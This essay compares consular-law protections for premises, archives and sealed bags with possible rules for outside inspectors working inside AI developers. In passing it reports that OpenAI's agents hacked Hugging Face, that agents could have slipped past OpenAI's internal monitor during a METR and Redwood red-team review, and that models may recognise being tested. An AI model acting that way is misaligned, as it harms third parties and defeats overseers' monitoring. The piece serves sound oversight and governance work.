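# Consular Premises and Sealed Bags as a Precedent for Inspecting AI Developers

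## What consular law protects, and who the parties to an AI inspection are

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a 1963 treaty, sets out how one State may keep consulates on another State's territory, and what the host may and may not do to them. It lets a foreign government run an office, store papers and receive sealed bags in a country whose authorities may not, with some exceptions, enter, search or open them. Outside inspection of AI developers raises a related problem, because inspectors would have to work for weeks or years inside buildings that somebody else owns and guards, and neither side would want to trust the other with everything it knows. States have about sixty years of experience with the consular rules, including how they are broken, which is a good reason to study them before writing new ones.

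### Consulates and the 1963 convention

An embassy represents one government to another and usually sits in the capital, while a consulate deals with people, trade and shipping. Consular staff issue passports to their own citizens and visas to foreigners, help citizens in trouble, act as notaries and examine ships' papers. A State normally has one embassy in a given country but may open several consulates there, each with its own district, if the host agrees. Embassies may also do consular work. They are covered by the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, which on several points protects them more strongly than the later consular treaty protects consulates. The consular treaty is more useful for a comparison with inspectors because it sets out what should happen when the host has good reason to be suspicious.

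According to the United Nations' status page for the *Vienna Convention on Consular Relations* (1963), a conference in Vienna negotiated the treaty between 4 March and 22 April 1963, and it came into force on 19 March 1967. Only 48 States signed it, but the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) now counts 182 parties. They include the United States, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so governments that agree on little else have accepted the same rules about each other's consulates.

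The convention calls the State that sends a consular post the sending State, and the State on whose territory the post works the receiving State. Inviolability legally bars the receiving State's authorities from entering, searching, seizing or opening the inviolable thing, and usually also requires them to protect it against other people. A consulate remains part of the receiving State's territory, and that State's law still applies there.

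According to the preamble, the purpose of consular privileges is "not to benefit individuals but to ensure the efficient performance of functions". The treaty protects a consul's correspondence with the home government because a consul who cannot write to it in private cannot do the job. The preamble therefore doesn't support a privilege that does nothing for the consul's work. An inspectorate (the body that sends inspectors to an AI developer) could make the same argument for its own protections, but it would have to show which part of the inspection would fail without each one.

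The convention's list of consular functions includes finding out, by lawful means, about the host State's commercial, economic, cultural and scientific life, and reporting on it to the government at home. But nothing on the list lets a consul enter a laboratory and demand to see its work. The only inspections it mentions are of ships and aircraft of the consul's own State, and of their crews. AI inspectors can therefore look to consular law for ways to protect their own papers, but not for help in gaining access to a developer's premises.

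### What an inspector would need to see

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up an AI model. Training a leading model takes months on thousands of specialised chips, but anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model on other hardware without repeating the training. The developer still has its original, so it may not notice the theft, and it cannot recall the copy. The thief can also train the copy further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Theft would hurt the inspectorate as well, because a stolen copy runs out of inspectors' sight and outside the rules they came to check.

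*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND and others, uses "confidentiality" to mean protecting sensitive information from unauthorised access, especially theft. The paper is mainly concerned with models, data and code, which are also what a verifier has to know about.

They divide the verifier's work according to whether the developer has declared its computing. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that the training run produced the model the developer says it did, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require. The rules might, for example, require tests of how much a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. For undeclared work, the verifier must account for all the computing in known data centres and then rule out hidden ones. A visitor to a developer's site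 can help with most of this, but can do little to find hidden sites.

Baker and colleagues propose both technical methods (security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use) and human ones (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, national intelligence services). They expect that a determined cheat could get around the technical methods until research on them has advanced a good deal. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, although their value depends on how well accomplices can lie. If that is right, an early inspection regime would consist largely of inspectors asking questions in person and taking notes. Consular law offers a lot of guidance on that kind of work, but rather less on sensors.

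The same logic applies to weights in storage. An inspector would need to know how many copies exist and where, which people and programs can read them, whether the access logs are complete, and whether the stored files are the ones the declared training run produced. The inspector could check most of this at a screen in the developer's building, without copying anything. Training code is harder to handle because an inspector who reads it learns the developer's methods, and a search at the gate can't detect what the inspector remembers.

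Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that inspectors could not avoid the difficulty by testing only the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend as much on the procedures and controls around the model as on the model itself. A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. Apollo, an AI evaluation group, wants to carry out embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the point about timing seems hard to dispute, since a test at release comes too late for anything that went wrong during training.

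### METR's review at OpenAI in 2026

Some outsiders have already had access to an AI developer's internal systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, each sent one employee to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to study the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two visitors could read OpenAI's internal codebase and documentation and the monitor's prompts and configuration. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wrote a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and METR published an account on 22 October.

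The visitors faced tighter limits on where and how they worked than on what they could read. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", with an escort on site. OpenAI also redacted some technical details from what the visitors published.

These terms make sense as a defence against theft, because a visitor who brings no computer and takes none home will find it hard to leave with the weights. But OpenAI, the company under review, owned the machines that held the visitors' working notes, so it could in principle have read what they typed, whether or not it ever did. A consul would be in a similar position if he wrote his dispatches at a desk in the host's foreign ministry and left them there overnight.

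This visit is easy to confuse with another from the same summer. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That investigation began as a two-day visit, and OpenAI then invited the team back twice.

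OpenAI has since made such visits a more regular arrangement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what assessors may see, depending on the task. The list covers much of what an inspector of training would ask for, including model checkpoints (saved states of a model during training), source code and training data.

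The clearest statement of conditions is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI approves each member of the team, supplies the devices and decides on any request for further access. It also sees the report before publication and may ask for redactions of non-public information. The public version leaves out results about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce takes no payment and may say publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which provides some independent oversight but is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

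Assessors' limited access to conversations has drawn criticism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes researchers who think the programme falls well short of that. Apollo's team, for example, must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who is not on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October by giving METR employee-level access.

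All of these are terms that a company chose to agree to. It could offer narrower ones next time, or none.

### Three parties where the convention has two

A consulate involves a sending State and a receiving State. An AI inspection involves an inspectorate, a developer and a host State, which is the State where the site is located.

| Party | Nearest counterpart in the convention | Secrets at stake | In METR's July–August visit |
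|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Sending State | Tests, notes, findings | METR and Redwood Research |
| Developer | None | Weights, training methods | OpenAI |
| Host State | Receiving State | None that the inspection turns on | United States |

This analogy has no legal force. The convention covers the consular posts of States, not inspectors or companies, so METR could not invoke it against OpenAI or an American court. The nearest thing to a loophole is the last item on the list of consular functions, which lets a sending State entrust its post with other tasks that the host's law does not forbid or to which the host does not object. A government could perhaps use this provision to have its consular staff visit an AI developer, but the developer would have no duty to let them in.

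No published proposal for AI inspection appears to rest on consular law. Proposals for AI treaties draw on arms control instead, as do Baker and colleagues. Arms control is the natural choice because its inspectors enter other people's facilities to look at things their hosts would like to hide. Consular law adds long experience with the more mundane side of a foreign presence, namely its offices, files and mail.

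Much of the difficulty comes from the empty cell in the table. In consular law the receiving State controls the territory and commands the police, so its promise alone covers most of what a consul has to fear. In an AI inspection, the developer owns the building and the computers, but the host State controls the police, the courts and the customs officers. A developer might promise by contract that nobody will read the inspectorate's notes, but that promise would not stop a search warrant or a customs search at the airport. If the developer is itself a State project, the arrangement is closer to the consular one, except that the receiving State is now the party under inspection.

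An AI inspection also has to protect both sides' secrets. The convention protects the visitor's papers from the host, but there is little need for it to protect the host's secrets from the visitor, because a consul has no right to see them, whereas an inspector comes to see the developer's. Full consular protection for an inspector's papers and bags would keep the developer from reading the inspector's notes, but it would also keep the developer from checking whether the inspector was taking out a drive with the weights on it.

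The inspectorate also has secrets to protect, both from the developer and from outsiders. A developer that knew the tests in advance could train a model to pass them, and one that read the draft findings could prepare its answers or remove the evidence. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it counted both as near-misses and raised its spending on security. A developer could fairly cite those incidents as a reason to keep the inspectors' notes on its own machines.

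## Consular premises and archives: where the host may not go and what it still controls

Inspectors who don't want to leave their notes on a developer's machines need a room of their own, and consular law has detailed rules for such a room. Article 31 of the convention covers a consulate's premises, and Article 33 covers its papers. Other articles leave the host considerable control over the people who work there.

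### The closed part of a consulate

Under the convention, consular premises are the buildings, parts of buildings and attached land that a post uses exclusively for its own purposes, whoever owns them. A consulate that rents two floors of an office block therefore has the same protection as one that owns a villa. Other agencies may have offices in the same building if those offices are separate from the consulate's, but they don't count as consular premises.

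In the United Nations text of the convention, Article 31 makes consular premises inviolable only "to the extent provided in this Article", and its ban on entry covers only the part that the post uses exclusively for its work. Article 31 does not list the rooms in that part, but it presumably includes a file room and excludes a staff flat on the top floor.

The ban applies to the authorities of the receiving State, such as police officers and tax officials. They may go in with the consent of the head of the post, someone the head has designated, or the head of the sending State's diplomatic mission, normally the ambassador. A clerk who opens the door to a police officer has not given valid consent unless the head of the post authorized the clerk to give it.

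In a fire "or other disaster requiring prompt protective action", the authorities may assume that the head of the post consents to their entry. When Bulgaria joined the convention in 1989, it declared a narrower reading, under which the authorities may enter if a representative of the sending State is present or if they have first taken all appropriate steps to get the head's consent. A government might understandably worry that other people would enter with the fire brigade.

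The host also has a "special duty" to take all appropriate steps to protect the premises against intrusion and damage, and to prevent any disturbance of the post's peace. This duty matters as much as the ban on entry, because without it a government that wanted a consulate's files could let a crowd take them.

Under the last paragraph of Article 31, the host may not requisition the premises, the furniture or the vehicles for national defence or public utility. It may still expropriate them if such a purpose makes this necessary, for example to build a railway line, but it must do everything possible to avoid impeding the consulate's work and must pay prompt, adequate and effective compensation.

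Embassies have stronger protection than consulates. Article 22 of the 1961 diplomatic convention closes the entire premises to the host and forbids search, requisition or attachment (seizure under a court order) there. The draft submitted to the 1963 Vienna conference would have given consulates much the same protection, but the States at the conference reduced it.

| | Consulate, 1963 convention | Embassy, 1961 convention |
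|---|---|---|
| Area closed to the host's authorities | Part used exclusively for the post's work | All the premises |
| Entry in a fire | Authorities may assume consent | Authorities need actual consent |
| Expropriation | Possible, with compensation | No provision for it |
| Home of the head of post or mission | Host may enter | Host may not enter |
| Search of official vehicles | Host may search | Host may not search |

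### Papers at all times and in all places

The rule on papers is much simpler. Under Article 33, consular archives and documents are inviolable "at all times and wherever they may be". Archives include papers, correspondence, books, films, tapes and registers, together with codes and ciphers and the furniture that keeps them safe. The definition dates from 1963 and doesn't mention computers. A laptop full of consular notes would seem to qualify, because the word "includes" leaves the list open, but a similar rule drafted today should name computers and drives expressly.

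Article 33 has no exclusive-use test and no exception for fires or suspected crime. A consul's notebook keeps its protection when the consul leaves it in a taxi. Firefighters who lawfully break down the file-room door still have no right to read the files. Under Article 44, consular staff in court proceedings may also refuse to give evidence about their official work or to hand over official papers.

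The convention's treatment of honorary consuls suggests that its drafters cared more about papers than about rooms. Honorary consuls are often local business people who do the job part-time. Their offices are not inviolable, although the host must protect them against intruders. Their official archives are inviolable, as long as the consuls keep them separate from their private letters and business papers. The same condition would be sensible for outside inspectors, who may well have other employers and projects, because it is hard to claim protection for a folder that mixes inspection notes with unrelated work.

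The protection also continues after a consulate closes. Article 27 requires the host to respect and protect the premises, property and archives, even in an armed conflict, whether the two States have broken off consular relations or the post has closed for some other reason. The sending State may give custody of them to a third State that the host accepts. If only the post has closed, a sending State with no embassy in the country may also give custody to another of its consulates there. Without this rule, a host could obtain the files by expelling the consular staff.

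### The host's remaining powers

A host can more easily tolerate rooms it may not enter because it controls so much else about a consulate. Under Article 4, a sending State needs the host's consent to open one. The sending State proposes the consulate's location, rank and district, subject to the host's approval. It needs consent again to move the consulate or open a second office elsewhere.

Article 20 lets the host limit the number of staff if the two States have not agreed on a number. The draft put to the conference let it insist on "reasonable and normal" limits, but the final text lets the host itself decide what is reasonable and normal, given local conditions and the needs of the post. This change makes the host's decision harder to challenge.

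The conference changed the rule on removing staff in the same direction. Under the draft, a host could have demanded a consul's removal only if the consul's conduct gave serious grounds for complaint, and the sending State could have asked what the grounds were. The draft limited removal in this way because a consulate issues visas and deals with ships every day, and an arbitrary expulsion would interrupt that work. Article 23 as adopted has no such condition. The host may at any time, without giving reasons, declare a consular officer *persona non grata* (unwelcome) or any other member of the staff not acceptable. The sending State must then recall the person or end their work at the post. If it does not do so within a reasonable time, the host may stop treating the person as consular staff. The host may also reject people before they arrive.

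Under Article 34, consular staff may travel freely in the host country, except in zones that its laws close or regulate for national security.

Consular officers also have less protection from the criminal law than diplomats, whom the host may not arrest at all. Under Article 41, the host may detain a consular officer before trial for a "grave crime" if the competent judicial authority so decides, and may imprison one after a final judgment. The convention doesn't define "grave crime". Article 43 gives consular officers and employees immunity from the host's courts only for acts performed as part of their consular functions. That immunity lasts after they leave the job, but it doesn't cover claims over private contracts or damage from traffic accidents.

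Article 55 obliges everyone with consular privileges to respect local law and stay out of the host's internal affairs, and it forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with consular functions. Breaking these duties does not cancel the protections, so the host's police must still ask before entering a consulate that its staff have misused.

### Tehran, 1979

During a demonstration in Tehran on 4 November 1979, an armed group of several hundred people overran the United States embassy and took the staff hostage. The next morning, militants seized the American consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz. The United States took Iran to the International Court of Justice (1980), the United Nations court that hears disputes between States.

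The court found no adequate proof that the militants were acting for the Iranian State when they attacked. It still held Iran responsible, because Iran had its own duty to protect the embassy and the consulates and did nothing during an assault of some three hours, despite repeated calls for help. Iran could not plead that it had been too weak to act. When another armed group seized the embassy in February 1979, a deputy prime minister and a contingent of Revolutionary Guards arrived within about an hour and a quarter and gave the building back. On 6 November, two days after the second attack, the authorities promptly removed militants from an Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah. The court concluded that Iran's failure was due to "more than mere negligence or lack of appropriate means".

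Later that month Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the occupation would continue until the United States handed over the former Shah. The court treated the militants as agents of the Iranian State from the time of that decree.

The consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz had not operated since they were attacked in February, and no American staff were inside. The court still found clear and serious breaches of the consular convention. The duty to protect a consulate evidently continues even when nobody is working there, as Article 27 would suggest.

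The embassy's steel doors did more than the treaty to keep its files secret. The militants needed more than two hours to get past the doors to the upper floor and another hour to get into the main vault, which gave the staff time to destroy some of the papers. The militants ransacked the rest, and they and the government-controlled media published documents that supposedly came from it. The court held that Iran was in continuing breach of the "absolute inviolability" of the archives, but no judgment could make the papers secret again.

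Khomeini and the militants justified the occupation by calling the embassy a centre of espionage. Iran never appeared in court to prove this, and the judges held that proof would have made no difference because the two Vienna conventions already provide remedies for such abuse. Since espionage can be hard to prove, or even to distinguish from lawful reporting, a host may expel staff without giving reasons. If the abuse is serious, it may break off diplomatic relations and close the mission. It may not use other remedies, such as occupying the building.

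The host gives up its power to search for evidence, and in exchange it can send consular staff home without evidence of wrongdoing.

According to the summary of its judgment in *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages immediately, place the embassy in the hands of the protecting power (a third State looking after American interests) and make reparation. It also barred Iran from putting the staff on trial or calling them as witnesses. Iran had already ignored a similar interim order in December 1979, which shows that a State determined to break these rules can do so for quite a long time.

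### Istanbul, 2018

Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living in the United States, walked into the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018 to collect papers for his marriage. Saudi officials killed him there. In this case the sending State committed the abuse, and the host had to decide how to handle a crime scene its police could not enter.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Annex to the Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2019), by its independent expert on extrajudicial executions, describes what happened next. On 5 October the Saudi crown prince said that Turkey was welcome to search the building. Around 11 October Turkish officials were offered a look round and a cup of coffee, but declined because they wanted to bring police and forensic teams. Meanwhile, 17 Saudi officials had begun coming and going, often working late into the night. A commercial cleaning crew arrived on the morning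 of 15 October.

Four Turkish crime-scene units entered the consulate at 20:18 that evening, thirteen days after the killing. Saudi officials stayed beside them for the six hours or so they had inside, and they could do little more than take swabs. One investigator remarked that the chemical tests for blood had produced fewer reactions than he would expect in a normal room. From 17 October, the investigators had about thirteen hours to search both the consul-general's residence and the consulate's vehicles. Saudi officials refused to let them drain a well at the residence.

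The rapporteur concluded that the consular convention did not oblige Saudi Arabia to let Turkish investigators into the consulate. But international law separately required it to cooperate in investigating the killing, which meant giving access promptly and in good faith. "Consular immunity was never intended to enable impunity", she wrote. She accepted that the Saudis could accompany the investigators everywhere, ask for a duplicate of every sample, and protect confidential consular papers by agreement. But none of this explained the six-hour limit or the cleaning, which in her view amounted to obstruction.

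She also thought Turkey was right not to force its way in. By about 4 October, Turkish intelligence was fairly certain that Khashoggi was dead, so a raid could no longer save him. Turkey could still negotiate, and it had other places to search. She therefore considered a new exception to the consulate's inviolability unnecessary and disproportionate, given how much relations between States depend on the Vienna conventions.

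*The murder of Jamal Khashoggi* (Milanovic, 2020) examines the conflict between the consulate's inviolability and the right to life. According to the UN Human Rights Council report, Milanovic's view is that Turkish police could arguably have entered lawfully on 2 October, while the attack was going on. They could have treated the attack as a "disaster", for which the convention assumes consent to enter, or relied on an implicit exception for saving a life. This seems right, although it stretches a clause that States wrote with fires in mind, and stretching it to cover a theft of data would be harder.

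Turkey held back even where the convention gave the Saudis no protection. A consul's home is not inviolable, and the host may search consular cars. Article 41 would also have allowed Turkey to arrest the consul-general for a grave crime, but he left the country on 16 October. Turkish officials told the rapporteur they had feared retaliation, including against Turkish citizens in Saudi Arabia. The rapporteur regretted that no other State or international body had offered to negotiate quick access on the two governments' behalf.

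### A locked inspectors' office on a developer's site

If inspectors had a locked office, their notes could stay in the building, as METR's did at OpenAI, but would be on the inspectors' own computers and behind their own lock. A developer whose main worry is what leaves the site might accept this.

Consular law suggests how to draw the boundary of the inspectors' room. The developer can own the room, since ownership makes no difference to what counts as consular premises, and can keep using the rest of the building as before. The room is protected because of the work done in it, so it should be no bigger than that work requires and should be used for nothing else. It would hold the inspectors' notes, tests, computers and a safe. It should not hold the developer's weights, because if the inspectors kept a copy of the model behind their own lock, the developer could no longer check on the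 thing it most needs to protect and would have good reason to object to the lock.

Article 31 would need additions to cover an inspectors' room on a developer's site. It keeps out only the authorities of the receiving State, because a consulate can rely on ordinary local law to keep out its landlord. The inspectors' landlord would be the developer they are inspecting, so the rule would have to name the developer's managers, security guards, cleaners and maintenance staff as well as the host State's police. It should also require both the developer and the host State to protect the room, since the developer's guards control the corridor outside and only the State can send police.

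The list of people who may consent to entry is easy to adapt. It would be the chief inspector, a named deputy, or the head of the inspectorate. The rule for fires is harder to adapt, because a data centre needs a quick response but the developer controls the alarm and could use it as a pretext to enter. Bulgaria's reading would help, because it calls for a representative to be present or for a real attempt to get consent first. The inspectors could also lock their papers in a safe inside the room and keep Article 33's stricter rule for the safe, so that firefighters could enter the room in an emergency without anyone gaining the right to open the safe.

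Whatever the legal rules, the developer supplies the walls, the electricity and the network. It could put a microphone in the ceiling or record network traffic, and the inspectors might never find out. In the Khashoggi case, Turkey had audio recordings from inside the Saudi consulate, though press reports differ on whether its intelligence service had planted devices or listened from outside. Saudi Arabia has its own security service and still could not keep its consulate private, so a few inspectors in a borrowed room should assume that somebody may be listening.

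The inspectors would need physical safeguards as well as legal ones. The obvious ones are locks to which the developer has no key, seals that show whether anyone has opened a door or cabinet, and regular searches for hidden devices. The inspectors' computers should encrypt everything they store and should not rely on the developer's network for anything confidential. The inspectors might also want a quick way to destroy the keys to their files, as the embassy staff in Tehran destroyed papers while the doors held. But an inspector could also use this to get rid of evidence of misconduct, so a third party outside the site could keep a second copy of the keys.

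The developer has its own legitimate fear that an inspector might hide stolen files in the one room its guards cannot search. Under the consular rules, it could ask for consent to search and, if refused, send the inspector home. The thirteen-day wait in Istanbul left time for a thorough cleaning, and someone with a copy of a model's weights would need much less time to hide it or pass it on. An inspection agreement should therefore settle in advance who will arrange a joint search and within how many hours. Several terms that the rapporteur accepted in the Saudi case would also be reasonable here: each side accompanies the other, confidential papers stay covered, and both sides get a copy of any sample.

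A rule like Article 27 matters if the inspection ends badly, because the developer or the host State might close the office just when the notes in it are most damaging. The agreement could require the developer to leave the office sealed until a custodian both sides have already accepted collects the contents.

### Removing an inspector who has found something

Article 23, which lets a host State remove consular staff without giving reasons, should not carry over to AI inspections in its present form. It works between States because the consul isn't there to investigate the host, and because the host can't search the consulate for proof of misconduct. Expelling a consul may be unfair, but it seldom hides anything. An inspector's job is to find out what the developer may not want known. If the developer had the same right, it could wait until an inspector asked for an incriminating log file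 and then declare the inspector unacceptable. A host State that wanted to shield its own developer could do the same, and could also refuse to renew the inspector's visa.

The risk of retaliation discourages hosts from expelling consuls, because governments often respond by expelling the host's own consuls. An inspectorate can't retaliate this way against an AI developer, because it has no developers to expel. Two States that inspected each other's AI projects would have some of this leverage, but a private body such as METR has very little beyond saying publicly what happened.

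The draft that the 1963 conference rejected would suit inspectors better than the text it adopted. A developer could object to a proposed inspector before arrival, for example because the person used to work for a competitor, without having to justify the objection. OpenAI already has this kind of say over Transluce's team. Once the work has started, the developer should have to give serious grounds in writing to remove an inspector, and someone else should judge those grounds. The chemical weapons treaty goes further and bars a State from having a named inspector removed from the team once the State has notice of the inspection.

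A developer that catches an inspector copying weights can't wait for a hearing. It could have a right to suspend that inspector's access to its systems immediately, provided the rest of the team can continue the inspection, a replacement comes quickly, and the suspended inspector's notes stay locked up under the team's control. Suspensions would still cause some delay, and a developer might be tempted to use them for that purpose, so repeated suspensions should count against the developer in the inspectors' report.

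The host's other powers need similar care. Article 20 would let a developer limit a site with thousands of chips to one inspector if it considered that number reasonable and normal, but only if the two sides had not agreed on a number, so they should agree on one. Article 34 would let the developer close any zone on security grounds, and the most secure zones are likely to be the ones that hold the weights. Article 4 is less of a problem, because the inspectors could propose a room close to the people and systems they need to see, and once the developer approved it, neither side could move the office alone.

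The limited immunities in Articles 41 and 43 look about right for inspectors. An inspector shouldn't face a lawsuit for reading trade secrets that the job required them to read. But stealing a model is not part of an inspection, so immunity for official acts should not cover it. A court could also order the arrest of a suspected thief if the host State's law treated the theft as a grave crime.

### The developer's own halls

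Inspectors must be able to enter a developer's training halls, even though nobody may enter the inspectors' office. A developer might object that this is unequal and propose making both inviolable. That would defeat the inspection, because the inspectors would have no findings for their office to protect.

The risk is real where a State runs the project. Article 55 and the Khashoggi case show that misuse of a consulate does not entitle the host to enter it. Training a leading model in a consulate is hardly practical, given the electricity and number of chips required, but a consulate could store one, since the files would fit on a few drives in a safe. If those drives counted as consular archives, the host could not lawfully open them. States that have inviolable server rooms abroad would have even more storage space. An agreement on AI inspection would need to require each party to declare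 any models it keeps in such places and to waive inviolability for them as far as the inspection requires.

The developer's secrets still need protection, but a ban on entry is the wrong way to protect them. Limits on what an inspector may see, copy and carry out can protect the weights while leaving the hall open to inspection.

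## The consular bag: opened before the sender's representative or sent back

Consular staff have to exchange papers and equipment with their own government, and the rule that keeps the host out of consular rooms does not protect items in transit. Article 35 of the consular convention therefore lets a consulate use all appropriate means of communication, including couriers, sealed bags and messages in code. Only a radio transmitter needs the host's consent. AI inspectors would have a similar problem, because they would want to bring in tests that the developer should not read and devices it has good reason to distrust.

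### What makes a package a consular bag

A consular bag may be one or more sacks, boxes or crates. Under Article 35, the packages must be visibly marked on the outside as a consular bag and may contain only official letters and papers, and articles "intended exclusively for official use". The courier carries an official document showing the courier's status and the number of packages. An officer at the border can therefore check the labels and count the packages without learning what is inside.

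According to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* (1989), a bag usually has a tag or label reading something like "official correspondence" and is closed with a wax or lead seal, or a padlock. The Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that drafts treaties, notes that the seal lets the sending government see whether anyone has opened the bag and gives the host government evidence against a false accusation of tampering.

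The Commission's fairly broad list of permissible contents includes letters, reports, coding equipment, rubber stamps, radio equipment, books and films. *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier*, Denza's 2020 introductory note, adds bulky items such as photocopiers. The convention sets no limit on size or weight. The Commission considered a clause under which the two States would agree on a maximum, but dropped it because a host might have refused all bags until they agreed on one. It still advised States to set a maximum by agreement.

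A package counts as a bag because of its marks, whatever it contains. Even if someone finds forbidden things in it, the Commission says in its commentary, it is "still a diplomatic bag deserving protection as such". If protection depended on the contents, a host would have to look inside a bag to find out whether it was allowed to, which would be worse than protecting a misused bag.

The host state must protect the courier and may not arrest or detain him. He can be a national of the host state only if the host consents. A consulate can also appoint a courier for a single trip or entrust the bag to the captain of a ship or airliner. The single-trip courier's immunity ends when he delivers the bag. The captain receives a document stating the number of packages but does not have a courier's immunity.

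In the International Law Commission's *Comments and observations received from Governments* (1988), Britain asked for the courier's document to include more particulars of each package, such as its serial number, destination, size and weight, which it said States already gave in practice. The Commission then put the packages' identification and destination into its draft, but not their size or weight. Such details make it harder to add or swap a package unnoticed on the way.

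### The open-or-return rule

The host may neither open nor detain a consular bag, but Article 35 lets it challenge one if its competent authorities have "serious reason to believe" that the bag contains something other than what the article permits. The convention doesn't define a serious reason or require the authorities to tell the sender what theirs is. Since they can't look inside, their evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example an informant, an odd weight or a noise.

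The host State's officials may then ask an authorized representative of the sending State to open the bag in their presence, but they do not open it themselves. Article 35 does not specify how closely they may inspect the contents. Official correspondence is inviolable under the same article, so the sensible reading is that they may confirm that an item is a document but may not read it. The article also does not cover what happens if the bag contains a gun.

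If the sending State's authorities refuse to have the bag opened, it goes back to its place of origin. They don't have to give a reason, and the article sets no other penalty for refusing.

A consular officer's own suitcase gets less protection than the consular bag. Under Article 50, a host state with serious reason to suspect the suitcase may inspect it in the officer's presence, and the officer cannot choose to send it home instead.

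Sending back a suspect bag works better for incoming bags than outgoing ones, because an incoming bag then leaves the country. An outgoing bag would presumably go back to the consulate that sent it, where the police still can't open it.

### The diplomatic bag and the reservations

The diplomatic convention of 1961 has almost the same rules on marks, contents and couriers, but no procedure for a suspect bag. Under its text, reproduced in the British statute *Diplomatic Privileges Act 1964, Article 27* (1964), the bag "shall not be opened or detained". Denza explains that the drafters put this sentence before the one on permitted contents so that nobody could argue that a bag with the wrong contents loses its protection. The host therefore has no means of checking whether the sender follows the rule on contents.

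Several States tried to reserve a power to have suspect diplomatic bags opened when they joined the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). The convention's status page lists their reservations, which are statements by which a State changes or excludes a treaty rule for itself. Kuwait, Libya and Saudi Arabia each claimed what is in substance the consular right to ask for a suspect bag to be opened before a representative of the mission, and to have it returned if the mission's government refused. Bahrain reserved a right to open a bag if it had serious grounds for presuming that the bag held prohibited imports or exports, without mentioning the sender's consent. Qatar would open a bag with its own foreign ministry's approval if it caught someone in the act of abusing it, but would follow something like the consular procedure if it only suspected abuse.

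Many governments objected, including the Soviet Union, the United States and France. France considered even the milder kind of reservation, which the Yemen Arab Republic had made, inconsistent with the object and purpose of the convention. Japan objected only to reservations that would let a host open a bag without the sender's consent. All these objectors now belong to the consular convention, where open-or-return is the law, so they were presumably concerned about what diplomatic bags carry rather than the procedure itself. Western governments explained it in roughly that way to the Commission in the 1980s. According to Denza, they regarded the weaker protection of consular bags as a conscious choice, because those bags were likely to carry less sensitive things.

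The open-or-return rule for consular bags has been law for decades, but there is little evidence of how it works in practice, which limits its value as a precedent. *Eighth report on the status of the diplomatic courier* (Yankov, 1988) quotes Australia's remark that no government was known to use consular bags at all. Article 35 lets a consulate send its papers in a *diplomatic* bag instead, and a government with that choice has little reason to pick the bag that the host can challenge. An AI inspection agreement should therefore give inspectors only one kind of protected package, because they would have no reason to use the weaker of two.

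### Rome in 1964 and London in 1984

In Rome in 1964, Italian authorities opened an Egyptian diplomatic bag and found a suspected spy drugged inside. Article 27 gave them no right to open it, although doing so seems justified in hindsight.

The first of two London cases began in April 1984, when a shot from the Libyan mission killed a policewoman, Yvonne Fletcher. A month earlier, a minister had told Parliament that the government couldn't be certain whether weapons were entering the country in diplomatic bags, because it was not allowed to open or detain them (Hansard, 1984, the official record of the British Parliament). In *Loopholes in the diplomatic bag*, a newspaper article from the weeks after the shooting, Beresford thought it almost certain that the murder weapon had come in under cover of diplomatic immunity. Denza lists the case among the abuses of the bag.

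Libya's reservation gave Britain a possible way around Article 27, because a State that claims a right to challenge other States' bags has little ground to object when they challenge its own. Britain did not use it. According to Hansard, the home secretary, Leon Brittan, told the Commons in June that Libya had never operated its reservation and that such reservations were "intensely undesirable".

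In July 1984, kidnappers seized Umaru Dikko, a former Nigerian minister whom the authorities in Lagos wanted to put on trial. The BBC's *The foiled Nigerian kidnap plot* describes how they injected him with an anaesthetic and laid him in a crate with an anaesthetist to keep him alive on the journey. Two more men got into a second crate. A Nigerian diplomat was waiting at the cargo terminal of Stansted airport, north of London, and a Nigerian Airways plane was ready to take the crates.

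British officials opened both crates. The government explained in Hansard that they "were not diplomatic bags as defined by the Vienna Convention". Denza specifies that they lacked official seals. The officials also invited a member of the Nigerian High Commission's staff, who was already at the airport, to inspect the crates.

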